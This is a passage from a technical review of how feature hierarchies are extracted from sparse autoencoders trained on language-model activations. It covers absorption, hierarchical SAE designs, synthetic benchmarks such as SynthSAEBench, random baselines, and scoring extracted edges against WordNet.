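| Tokens on which the bird latent fires | 300 | 300 |
| Average L0 over the 1,000 tokens | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| $P(\text{animal} \mid \text{bird})$ | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine between the two directions | 0 | 0.71 |

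Absorption removes the edge from animal to bird, although every bird activation still contains the animal direction and a probe would find it. Absorption can also add an edge. If an organism latent still fires on birds, the edge from organism to bird is no longer redundant, because the path through animal is gone. The extracted hierarchy then shows bird and animal as siblings under organism.

Absorption lowers the co-activation of parent and child but raises their cosine, so an absorbed child might be detectable from its direction. But the fish latent can absorb the animal direction too. The bird and fish latents would then have a cosine of 0.5, not far below the 0.71 between parent and child.

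*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrated the effect by training an SAE on artificial activations in which a child feature fired only when its parent did. The parent latent learned to fire only when the child was absent, and the child latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The paper also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. In real SAEs, it found latents that seemed to detect words beginning with a given letter but failed on some seemingly arbitrary words, because other latents had absorbed the letter's direction.

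The standard absorption test uses spelling because the right answer is known for every token. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the test trains a probe to recognise each first letter and identifies the main latents for that letter. It then examines tokens that the probe classifies correctly but these latents miss. If another active latent aligns with the probe's direction and contributes enough to the probe's answer, the test counts a case of absorption. A good score therefore applies to spelling edges, such as the one from "starts with S" to "short", and we can only infer that semantic edges, such as the one from "animal" to "bird", would behave similarly.

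Absorption can also be partial. Let $\delta$ be the share of the animal direction that the bird latent has taken over. On a bird token, the animal latent fires at strength $1 - \delta$ and the bird latent contributes $b + \delta a$, so the reconstruction is still exact:

$$(1 - \delta)\,a + (b + \delta a) = a + b$$

At $\delta = 0.8$ the animal latent fires at 0.2 instead of 1, yet conditional co-activation is still 1. Co-activation falls to 0 only when absorption is complete, or slightly earlier if very weak activations don't count. Grandien and colleagues call the partial case soft absorption. To detect it, they check whether the parent is usually at least as active as the child, and whether the parent's activation rises with that of its most active child.

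The choice of sparsity penalty affects how much training favours absorption. A penalty on L0 rewards only complete absorption, while a penalty on the total strength of the activations rewards every increase in $\delta$. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) suggests measuring sparsity instead by the number of bits needed to record which latents are active. If a token is not about an animal, we don't need to record whether it is about a bird. If 10 per cent of tokens are about animals and 3 per cent about birds, recording "animal" and then "bird" takes 0.557 bits per token, while recording "other animal" and "bird" separately takes 0.560. This measure therefore favours keeping the parent active, but only slightly in this example. L0 favours absorption much more strongly, because absorption reduces the number of active latents per token from 0.13 to 0.10.

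### Splitting and mixing

As an SAE gets larger, one general latent often splits into several specific ones, such as a punctuation latent into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. This is called feature splitting. Its effect on the hierarchy depends on whether the general latent remains. If a bird latent remains and the SAE adds latents for owls and herons, the hierarchy gains two correct edges. If the bird latent disappears, owl and heron attach directly to animal. Compared with the reference hierarchy, the extracted one would then lack one concept and have two edges that skip a level.

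An SAE may also learn a latent for a combination, such as "red triangle", either instead of or alongside separate latents for "red" and "triangle". If it has all three, the combined latent can have two parents. The combined latent may have no parents if it has absorbed the "red" and "triangle" directions.

A strong sparsity penalty can also remove the children and leave only the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this pays. Suppose that $k$ children are active at once, each consisting of the parent direction plus a specific part of length $\alpha$, and that each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using $k$ child latents costs $\lambda k$. Using one parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so the parent alone is at least as cheap when

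$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For a text about apples, bananas and pears with $\alpha = 0.5$, a single fruit latent gives a lower loss than separate child latents once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.375. If only one fruit is present, the child latent always gives the lower loss. The paper calls both cases absorption, although the parent replaces the children in the first. Two reports of low absorption may therefore refer to opposite problems.

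An SAE that is too small mixes correlated features in one latent. Suppose that an SAE has room for an animal latent but not for a bird latent, and take the same 1,000 tokens, with activation $a$ for 700 of them and $a + b$ for the other 300. If we ignore the SAE's offsets, the single direction with the smallest squared error is the main axis of these activations, which is proportional to

$$a + 0.37\,b.$$

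The animal latent is therefore tilted about 20 degrees towards the bird direction. Adding the latent's direction to an activation would make the output somewhat more bird-like, even when the text is about fish.

Mixing can remove edges as well as add them. If one latent fires on 300 birds and 60 aeroplanes, perhaps because both fly, its co-activation with "animal" falls to 300/360, or 0.83. The edge passes the 0.75 threshold in *CFM* but fails the 0.9 threshold that Grandien and colleagues used. A mixed latent also fires on more inputs than either of its concepts would alone, so the latent for birds and aeroplanes could become the parent of an "airport" latent, placing "airport" under a latent labelled "bird".

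### SAEs with structure built in

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption by making general latents useful without the specific ones. In the version with nested dictionaries, small sets of latents sit inside larger ones. Grandien and colleagues used sets of 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144 latents. Each set has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, and the loss adds up the errors:

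$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|x - \hat{x}_{1 \ldots m}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1 \ldots m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Suppose the animal latent is in the smallest set and the bird latent is only in a larger one. On a bird token, the smallest set has a squared error of 1 if the animal latent fires, because only $b$ is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Training therefore pushes the animal latent to fire on birds. This protection doesn't apply when both latents first appear in the same set. A set of 96 latents is also very small, so it is likely to mix correlated features.

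Nested sparsity uses one dictionary but varies the number of active latents. Grandien and colleagues reconstructed each activation from the 64 strongest of 6,144 latents, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them, and gave the most weight to the first reconstruction. When many latents can be active, those for animal and bird can be active together. Neither version of the Matryoshka SAE provides the parent-child edges between latents, so researchers still have to extract them afterwards. The same is true of a related design that gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties without nesting them.

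Matching pursuit picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposed this design for hierarchies in which directions are perpendicular across levels but may overlap within a level, as Park and colleagues' geometry predicts.

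For an activation $2a + b$, matching pursuit would pick animal first and then bird. But if the dictionary also has a latent along $a + b$, matching pursuit picks that one first because it matches better (2.12 against 2). Choosing latents one at a time is therefore not enough to prevent absorption. Grandien and colleagues could not use co-activation to extract a hierarchy from this design on most of the image activations they tried.

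The other three designs define the edges themselves. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, every latent below the top layer has an assigned parent and can be active only if that parent is. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. At intervals, the training procedure takes children that have stopped firing and moves them to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

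*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues) calls its design H-SAE, and *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calls its design HSAE. The acronyms are so similar that the authors' names are a safer way to tell the designs apart.

Muchane and colleagues give every parent latent a small SAE of its own. The steps are:

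1. An ordinary SAE finds the 32 strongest parent latents.
2. For each of them, a learned matrix projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions that belongs to that parent.
3. A small SAE in that space picks one child from 16 or 64.
4. Another matrix maps the child's contribution back to the full space, and the model adds it to the parent's.

If $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and direction of parent $j$, the reconstruction is

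$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{active}} \left( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x) \right).$$

The small SAE runs only if its parent is active, so a child can't be active in place of its parent. Adding the child's contribution to the parent's follows Park and colleagues' geometry. The loss also includes the error from using the parents alone, at a tenth of the usual weight. Without this term, a parent could merely switch on its children and have no meaning of its own.

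Luo and colleagues train four separate SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each latent can have one parent in the next smaller SAE, so the result is a forest of trees. Since every SAE reconstructs the whole activation with its own L0 of about 50, parent and child don't compete for the same places, which reduces the incentive for absorption between levels. Two additions to the training link the levels. One is a small penalty on the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's:

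$$\Big\|f_p(x) - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\Big\|^2$$

The other is random swapping, which replaces about 5 per cent of the parents' contributions with those of their children. Every 5,000 training steps, the procedure assigns each child to the parent with the most similar encoder direction, except for the 20 per cent of latents with the weakest matches, which it leaves unattached.

When bird is the only active child of animal, the penalty has the awkward side effect of pulling the bird latent towards a copy of its parent, because the penalty is zero only if the two make the same contribution. The penalty's weight is only 0.01, and Luo and colleagues found that making it too large worsened reconstruction.

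| Design | Where the edges come from | Is the parent active whenever its child is? |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs | extracted afterwards | encouraged, not guaranteed |
| Matching pursuit | extracted afterwards | not guaranteed |
| Cao and colleagues | assigned, then adjusted in training | always |
| Muchane and colleagues | fixed places for children under each parent | always |
| Luo and colleagues | reassigned by similarity during training | encouraged, not guaranteed |

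If a design always makes a parent feature active when its child is active, perfect co-activation is not evidence of a semantic hierarchy. The design would still score 1 if we placed "sandwich" under "bird".

### Evidence that the built-in hierarchies are semantic

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It had less absorption than a standard SAE on the first-letter test, and absorption rose more slowly as the SAE grew. They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE. Both results suggest that the latents are more general, but neither shows whether the child latents belong under their parents.

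The evidence for that consists of examples. An airport latent had children for American airports, for the word "airport" and for airport size, and a latent for question words had children for "what", "where" and "who". Some other edges are not "is a kind of" relations, such as divorce under marriage and Stanford under the Bay Area. Muchane and colleagues published hundreds of examples, which makes it easier to look for failures, but they did not compare the edges with a reference hierarchy or with shuffled children.

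Their design also always picks a child, even when none fits. In a version trained on Gemma's unembedding vectors, most of the selected children had strengths close to zero. A few were strong and relevant, such as the child for Midwestern states, under the parent for US states, when the word was "Chicago". Edge counts for this design should therefore exclude very weak children.

Luo and colleagues compared their forest with one built from four independently trained SAEs, using the same rule to match children to parents. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the parent was active on 77 per cent of the occasions when its child was, against 66 per cent for the independent SAEs. They also predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was. This prediction had 21.3 mismatches with the parent's real activity, against 36.1 for the independent SAEs. Without the penalty that links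 parents to children, there were 29.7 mismatches.

These gains are real, but they result partly from the penalty itself, which trains parents and children to match. The average co-activation of 0.77 is also well below the 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues require for a single edge. In Qwen3 4B it was only 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the independent SAEs, so a child usually fired without its parent. Absorption on the first-letter test fell by half in the largest SAE, from 0.156 to 0.078, but in the smallest it was slightly higher than in the independent SAE.

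Their most direct evidence about meaning comes from a language model acting as judge. They sampled 5,000 parent-child pairs, gave Qwen3-Max 15 passages on which each latent fired, and asked whether one latent's concept was a more specific version of the other's. The judge answered yes more often for their forest than for the independent SAEs. But they didn't ask which latent was more general, so a hierarchy with parents and children swapped could have scored just as well. Random pairs would also show how often the judge answers yes for unrelated latents, which the comparison with independent SAEs doesn't measure. Asking the judge to name the parent, and including sibling pairs and random pairs, would make the test much stronger with little extra work.

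## Checking the extraction method on synthetic activations

Suppose a method extracts a hierarchy from a language model and places "heron" directly under "animal", skipping "bird". The model may not group herons with other birds, the SAE may have absorbed the animal or bird feature, or the rule for drawing edges may have rejected a correct edge, and on a real model we can't tell which. With synthetic activations, we choose the features and edges ourselves, so the model can't be the cause and we can trace each wrong edge to the step that produced it.

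The scores researchers use to judge SAEs need the same check. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations and added a perfect one whose latents were the true features. One common score measures how well removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier. At its usual setting, this score ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect one. With 500 latents removed, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). This test can't be run on a real model, because nobody knows what a perfect SAE for one would look like.

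### Generating an activation

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is the most developed source of synthetic activations. It gives each feature $i$ a random direction $d_i$ of length 1 and a firing probability $p_i$, then generates each activation in six steps.

1. Draw a number $g_i$ for every feature from a normal distribution. Feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability $p_i$. For a feature that should fire 10 per cent of the time, this is 1.28. The numbers are weakly correlated, so some features fire together more often than chance would predict.
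2. Give each firing feature a strength $c_i = \max(0,\ \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean, $\sigma_i$ the spread and $\epsilon_i$ random noise.
3. Switch off every child whose parent is silent.
4. If several siblings are still active, keep one at random.
5. Multiply each remaining child's strength by its parent's strength, divided by the parent's mean strength.
6. Multiply each direction by its strength and add the results, along with a fixed offset $b$:

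$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

The table follows the organism example through these steps, with a mean strength of 5 for organism and animal.

| Strength after | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing strengths | 5.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Switching off children of silent parents | 5.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Keeping one sibling | 5.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
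| Scaling by the parent | 5.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |

Flower goes because plant is silent, and fish loses the draw against bird. Organism is at its mean strength, so animal stays at 4.0, but animal is below its own mean, so bird shrinks to $4.5 \times 4.0/5.0 = 3.6$. The activation is

$$a = 5.0\,d_{\text{organism}} + 4.0\,d_{\text{animal}} + 3.6\,d_{\text{bird}} + b.$$

An SAE sees only the 768 numbers in $a$.

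The program switches a child feature off whenever its parent is off, which makes the child rarer than intended, so it raises the child's initial probability to compensate. If bird should fire on 3 per cent of activations and animal on 10 per cent, the program gives bird an initial probability of 30 per cent. Bird then fires on 3 per cent of activations overall, because it can fire only when animal does. A further correction allows for draws in which a feature is switched off in favour of a sibling.

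The hierarchy is encoded only in which features fire together. The directions of a parent and its child are no more related than those of any other two features, so comparing the true directions would not reveal the hierarchy. The direction $d_{\text{bird}}$ represents what distinguishes birds from other animals, as in the geometry that Park and colleagues predicted.

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which every parent has four children and the lowest features are three levels below the root. The other 5,504 have no parents or children. On average, 34 features are active at once. Because there are far more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about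 as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end processor, so researchers can repeat the test with many settings.

### How well SAEs recover the features

SynthSAEBench has two main scores for recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs latents with true features one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average absolute cosine within the pairs:

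$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, and $w_j$ the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. Without one-to-one pairing, a hundred copies of the same good latent would all count as successes. Random directions score above zero because in 768 dimensions even a random vector has a cosine of roughly 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 features.

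The other score, F1, compares firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really active, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs at several levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of about 0.78, although their reconstructions were relatively poor. Linear probes trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

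Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its MCC and F1 fell. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations more closely. Anyone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would have picked this design. The overall pattern was the same with deeper trees, which had six levels below the root and two children per parent.

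SAEs have since caught up with the probes on F1. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how one of the benchmark's creators left Anthropic's model Claude to run experiments on it. Claude raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. One of its changes came from a 2010 algorithm that corrects the latents' strengths over several steps instead of computing them all at once. Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 from Claude agents working on the same task. Their method checks each active latent after encoding and switches it off if the reconstruction doesn't need it. These methods were tuned to one synthetic model, and tests on real models have been inconclusive.

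The best achievable MCC is lower. When the post's author gave a decoder with 4,096 latents the true firings, it reached only about 0.87, because a decoder that small mixes some of the other 12,288 features into its directions. An MCC of 0.84 is therefore closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test with no hierarchy or correlations. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0, and researchers working on a real model could not know either number. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

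| | Explained variance | Features recovered by TopK | Features recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | about 0.67 for the three designs in the last column | 99.9% | almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Some features much rarer than others | about 0.71 for all four designs | 43% | 7–9% |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit gives the SAE fewer ways to reconstruct the activations without learning the true features. TopK's success in the first version also shows that the data contained enough information to find nearly all the features. The other designs reconstructed the activations reasonably well without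 finding that many.

The test is harsh in one respect, however, because its features overlap heavily. Suppose that every active feature has strength 1 and we detect a feature by taking the inner product of its direction with the activation. An active feature gives about 1. An inactive one gives noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, so about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would score above 1, twice the number of active features. In SynthSAEBench, the same calculation gives noise of only $\sqrt{34/768} \approx 0.21$, and almost no inactive feature would score that high. Korznikov and colleagues' features overlap far more than those in SynthSAEBench, so their argument that more realistic data could only be harder holds for correlations but not for overlap.

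In the version with unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts this pattern. It proves that, under certain assumptions, SAEs recover more of the features as they get larger, starting with the most common, even when the features form a hierarchy. But the proof covers only SAEs whose reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible for their size. In the version with equal frequencies, the true features would reconstruct the activations perfectly, so an SAE that explains 67 per cent of the variance is far from the optimum, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

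A parent is active whenever any of its children is, so it is at least as common as each of them. Losing the rare features should therefore remove the lowest levels of a hierarchy first, leaving it correct but too shallow. Absorption, by contrast, damages parents.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK recovered the features best, with an average best cosine of 0.64 at an L0 of 20, and Matryoshka worst, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, but they had not tested plain TopK, and they had adjusted how they trained their Matryoshka SAEs to prevent latents from going unused. The two papers also used different recovery scores. The ranking of designs evidently depends on training details, so researchers should test the exact training procedure they intend to use on the real model.

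### Why these scores don't grade edges

Both recovery scores average over single features, so an SAE can score well on them while losing the hierarchy. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 animal tokens are birds, and the bird latent has completely absorbed the animal direction. The animal latent fires only on the other 700 tokens, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.7 and its F1 is 0.82. The bird latent fires on exactly the right tokens, so its F1 is 1. The average F1 is 0.91, higher than that of the best SAE in the original benchmark, even though the edge between the two latents is lost.

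This calculation assumes that the bird latent points slightly more towards the bird feature than the animal feature. If it pointed slightly more towards the animal feature, it would be scored as an animal detector that misses 70 per cent of animals, and the average F1 would fall to 0.64. The latents would still fire on the same tokens, and the edge would still be missing.

Small errors can also remove edges. Suppose the animal latent misses 12 per cent of animals at random and never fires on non-animals. Its F1 is 0.94, but it is active on only 88 per cent of birds. At the 0.9 threshold that Grandien and colleagues used, it would lose its edge to bird, and probably its edges to its other children. If it missed the same number of animals but no birds, the edge to bird would survive.

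### Counting true and false edges

Grandien and colleagues note that comparisons with a known hierarchy have mostly used small synthetic datasets. SynthSAEBench already contains everything needed for a larger test that scores edges, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not score them.

1. Train the SAE on synthetic activations, then build the graph from a fresh sample, using the same thresholds and pruning rules as for the real model.
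2. Match latents to true features one to one. For a graph built from co-activation, it makes sense to match by firing, using the F1 of every possible pair, and to leave a latent unmatched if even its best F1 is low. Matching by direction as well shows whether the result depends on this choice.
3. Look up each extracted edge in the true hierarchy. An edge with an unmatched latent at either end counts as false.
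4. Calculate precision, the share of extracted edges that are true, and recall, the share of true edges that the method found.

The kind of false edge often points to its cause.

| Extracted edge | Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| organism → bird | skips a level | the animal latent is missing, or is silent on birds |
| bird → animal | reversed | the animal latent fires on little besides birds |
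| bird → fish | joins siblings | the latent matched to bird also fires on fish |
| plant → bird | joins different branches | the plant latent fires on almost everything, or mixes several features |

The recommended SAE is too small to represent every feature, so recall needs careful interpretation. SynthSAEBench assigns the most common features to the roots, the next most common to the level below, and so on. If an SAE learned exactly the 4,096 most common features, it would represent both the parent and the child for only 3,968 edges.

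| Level | Features | Edges to parents | Edges among the 4,096 most common features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| One below | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Two below | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Three below | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,408 |
| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16,384 | 10,752 | 3,968 |

Such an SAE can therefore reach a recall of at most 37 per cent. Recall is best split into two factors, the share of true edges for which the SAE has both features and the share of those edges that the extraction rule finds. If the factors are 37 and 80 per cent, overall recall is about 30 per cent, and most of the loss comes from the size of the SAE rather than the rule.

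Chanin's perfect SAE is a useful control. A child in this data never fires without its parent, so the perfect SAE has a co-activation of 1 on every true edge, and the standard procedure should find all 3,968 true edges and no false ones. If it doesn't, the extraction rule is at fault. For example, the fivefold test for parents would reject every edge beneath the most common root, because that root fires on about 40 per cent of activations and the test allows at most 20 per cent.

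Chanin also used an SAE with random weights and one with its latents' directions shuffled. Shuffling the directions doesn't change which latents fire, so it doesn't change the graph, and it affects the result only if we match latents to features by direction. To find the chance level for either kind of matching, we can shuffle the matched features among the latents. Precision should then fall to about 1 in 4,200, the chance that a random ordered pair of the 4,096 most common features is a true edge. Even if we shuffle only within each level, a random root would be the right parent for a feature one level down only 1 time in 128.

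These controls don't test whether SAE training itself creates edges. To test that, we can generate activations from the same features without switching off child features when their parents are inactive. We adjust the initial probabilities so that each feature is as common as before. These activations have no true edges, so any edges the method extracts are false.

The standard settings also need some changes. The features outside the trees are the rarest, so an SAE with 4,096 latents will learn few of them. Making some of them common would let us test whether the method leaves unrelated features unlinked.

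Another problem is that parents may seldom fire alone. Firing probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a feature's rank, and below the roots a child's rank is four to five times its parent's. Each of the four children should therefore fire a little under half as often as the parent. Only one child may fire at a time, so the children can't all reach that rate, and most of these parents probably have an active child almost every time they fire. The children's latents could then absorb the parent completely, leaving the SAE no need for a parent latent. Researchers should count how often each parent fires alone and make the children rarer if necessary. Otherwise, a method might score poorly for missing parents that the SAE didn't need to learn from this data.

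It also helps to let sibling features fire together, as those for birds and fish do in a text about a lake. Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for when an SAE will use one parent latent instead of several child latents, and tested it on synthetic families of features. In 12 of 16 settings, trained SAEs switched from child latents to the parent at about the predicted level of sparsity. In the other four, which had the largest families, with 16 children each, the SAEs kept both parent and child latents. The standard version of SynthSAEBench can't reveal this loss of parent-child edges, because it lets only one child of a parent be active at a time.

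Finally, the test should cover several levels of L0. Co-activation depends mostly on the parent latent's recall, which rises with L0, so the L0 with the best F1 may not recover the most edges.

### Random baselines on real models

On a real model we can't count true edges, but we can check whether a trained SAE does better than one that has learned much less. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines, each with part of the SAE held at or near random values:

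- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the SAE learns when each latent should fire.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when a latent fires are random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

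They trained these on 500 million tokens of web text, alongside ordinary SAEs, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy measures how well texts can be classified from a single latent, and guessing would score 0.50.

| | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
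| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model describe what activates each latent, then tested whether the description predicted when the latent fired on other texts. These predictions were 90 per cent accurate for the trained SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, they were more than 70 per cent accurate for about 30 per cent of latents. A convincing label on a latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found one of the model's features, and a hierarchy of convincing labels is weak evidence for the same reason.

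Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in every comparison, and significantly better probing or editing in 41 of 60 cases. There may be real differences in the other 19 cases too, undetected because each setting had only three training runs. The results do show that the usual scores differ surprisingly little between trained SAEs and partly random ones.

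The editing score can also make a failed edit look partly successful. In this test, the researchers change the latents for "Paris" so that the model's answers place the city in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak. The score averages the success of the intended change with the share of other facts left intact. An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5, because it leaves all the other facts intact. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the editing had probably failed for all of them. In layer 12, the trained SAE scored clearly above 0.5, while the frozen decoder scored barely above it.

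The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it is not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, and the SAE can still learn when the latent fires. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, the largest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature fell to about 0.31. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score only to 0.64. The latents' directions therefore seem to matter less for these two scores than one would expect.

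The frozen encoder is the most useful of the three baselines for a hierarchy built from co-activation, because the edges depend on when latents fire, and an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn that. Researchers should first run the edge test on a frozen-encoder SAE trained on synthetic activations. If this SAE recovers nearly as many true edges as a fully trained one, the extraction rule is probably picking up correlations that appear even with random detectors, and edges extracted from a real model would be weak evidence of what the SAE had learned.

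## Scoring an extracted hierarchy on real activations

A real model has no list of true edges, so we have to compare the extracted hierarchy with a reference such as WordNet. Because WordNet's edges join concepts and the extracted edges join latents, we need to work out which latent, if any, corresponds to a concept such as "bird" before scoring.

### Matching latents to concepts

We can match latents to concepts by comparing when each latent fires with what the text is about. SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people tagged words with their WordNet meanings, provides suitable labels. A token tagged "owl" also counts as an example of bird, animal and organism, because these lie above it in WordNet. We run the model on the texts and calculate F1 for each latent-concept pair, as in the synthetic test.

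Suppose the texts contain 1,000 animal tokens, 300 of them for birds, and a latent fires on 250 bird tokens, 10 tokens for other animals and 40 unrelated tokens.

| Candidate concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| animal | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

F1 is highest for "bird", the correct concept. Choosing by precision alone would give "animal". Precision can never be higher for a concept than for a broader one that contains it because, for example, every bird token is also an animal token.

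Other measures can mislead when the concept is rare. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) matched latents to parts of speech on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. It used AUC to measure how well a token's part of speech predicts whether a latent fires, and many latents that fire very often scored about 0.8 in early layers. This works for categories as common as nouns. But if only 300 of the 200,000 tokens were birds, a latent that fired on three of them and nothing else would have an AUC above 0.99 but an F1 of 0.02.

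With thousands of latents to choose from, some latent will match a rare concept fairly well by luck. We should therefore choose the matches on one half of the texts and report their F1 on the other half. We also need a minimum F1, below which a latent stays unmatched. We should leave edges with an unmatched latent out of the score and report how many there are. The synthetic test counts them as false, but that would be unfair here because many latents respond to punctuation, grammar or topics that WordNet's nouns don't cover. *RaTE* (2023), a paper on evaluating taxonomies, lists gaps in coverage and the difficulty of mapping concepts among the weaknesses of comparing a taxonomy with a reference.

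Several latents may also detect the same concept, such as one for birds in recipes and one for birds in the wild. One-to-one matching keeps only one of them, so a correct edge to the other doesn't count. Many-to-one matching treats them as a single unit that is active whenever any of them is, so correct edges to either count, but it can hide a missing parent. If an SAE had latents for birds, fish and mammals but none for animals in general, combining the three would make it appear to have a good animal detector. Requiring each latent to reach an F1 of 0.5 on its own would prevent this in our example, because a perfect bird latent has an F1 of only 0.46 as an animal detector. If the two kinds of matching give very different scores, the result depends heavily on how the SAE has split its concepts.

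Good matches also make correct edges more likely, because the labels are nested. If the animal latent fires on 95 per cent of the 1,000 animal tokens, it misses 50. If those misses are spread evenly, its conditional co-activation with birds is 0.95, above the threshold of 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues used for an edge. If all 50 are birds, the latent still fires on 250 of the 300 bird tokens, but the figure drops to 0.83, below the threshold. For well-matched latents, the edge score therefore depends mostly on whether the parent's misses are concentrated in one child, as they are under absorption. The share of reference concepts with a good match is just as informative and is worth reporting alongside the edge score.

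### Scoring the edges

Suppose that we have matched latents to every organism concept except fish, and that the method extracts these edges:

```
organism
├── plant
│   └── flower
├── animal
│   └── tree
└── bird
```

Three of the five extracted edges are in the reference hierarchy, which has six edges. We can also score every pair of a concept and one of its ancestors, whether or not an edge joins them directly. The extracted hierarchy has seven such pairs, and all except animal and tree are among the reference's ten.

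| | Extracted | Correct | In the reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edges | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
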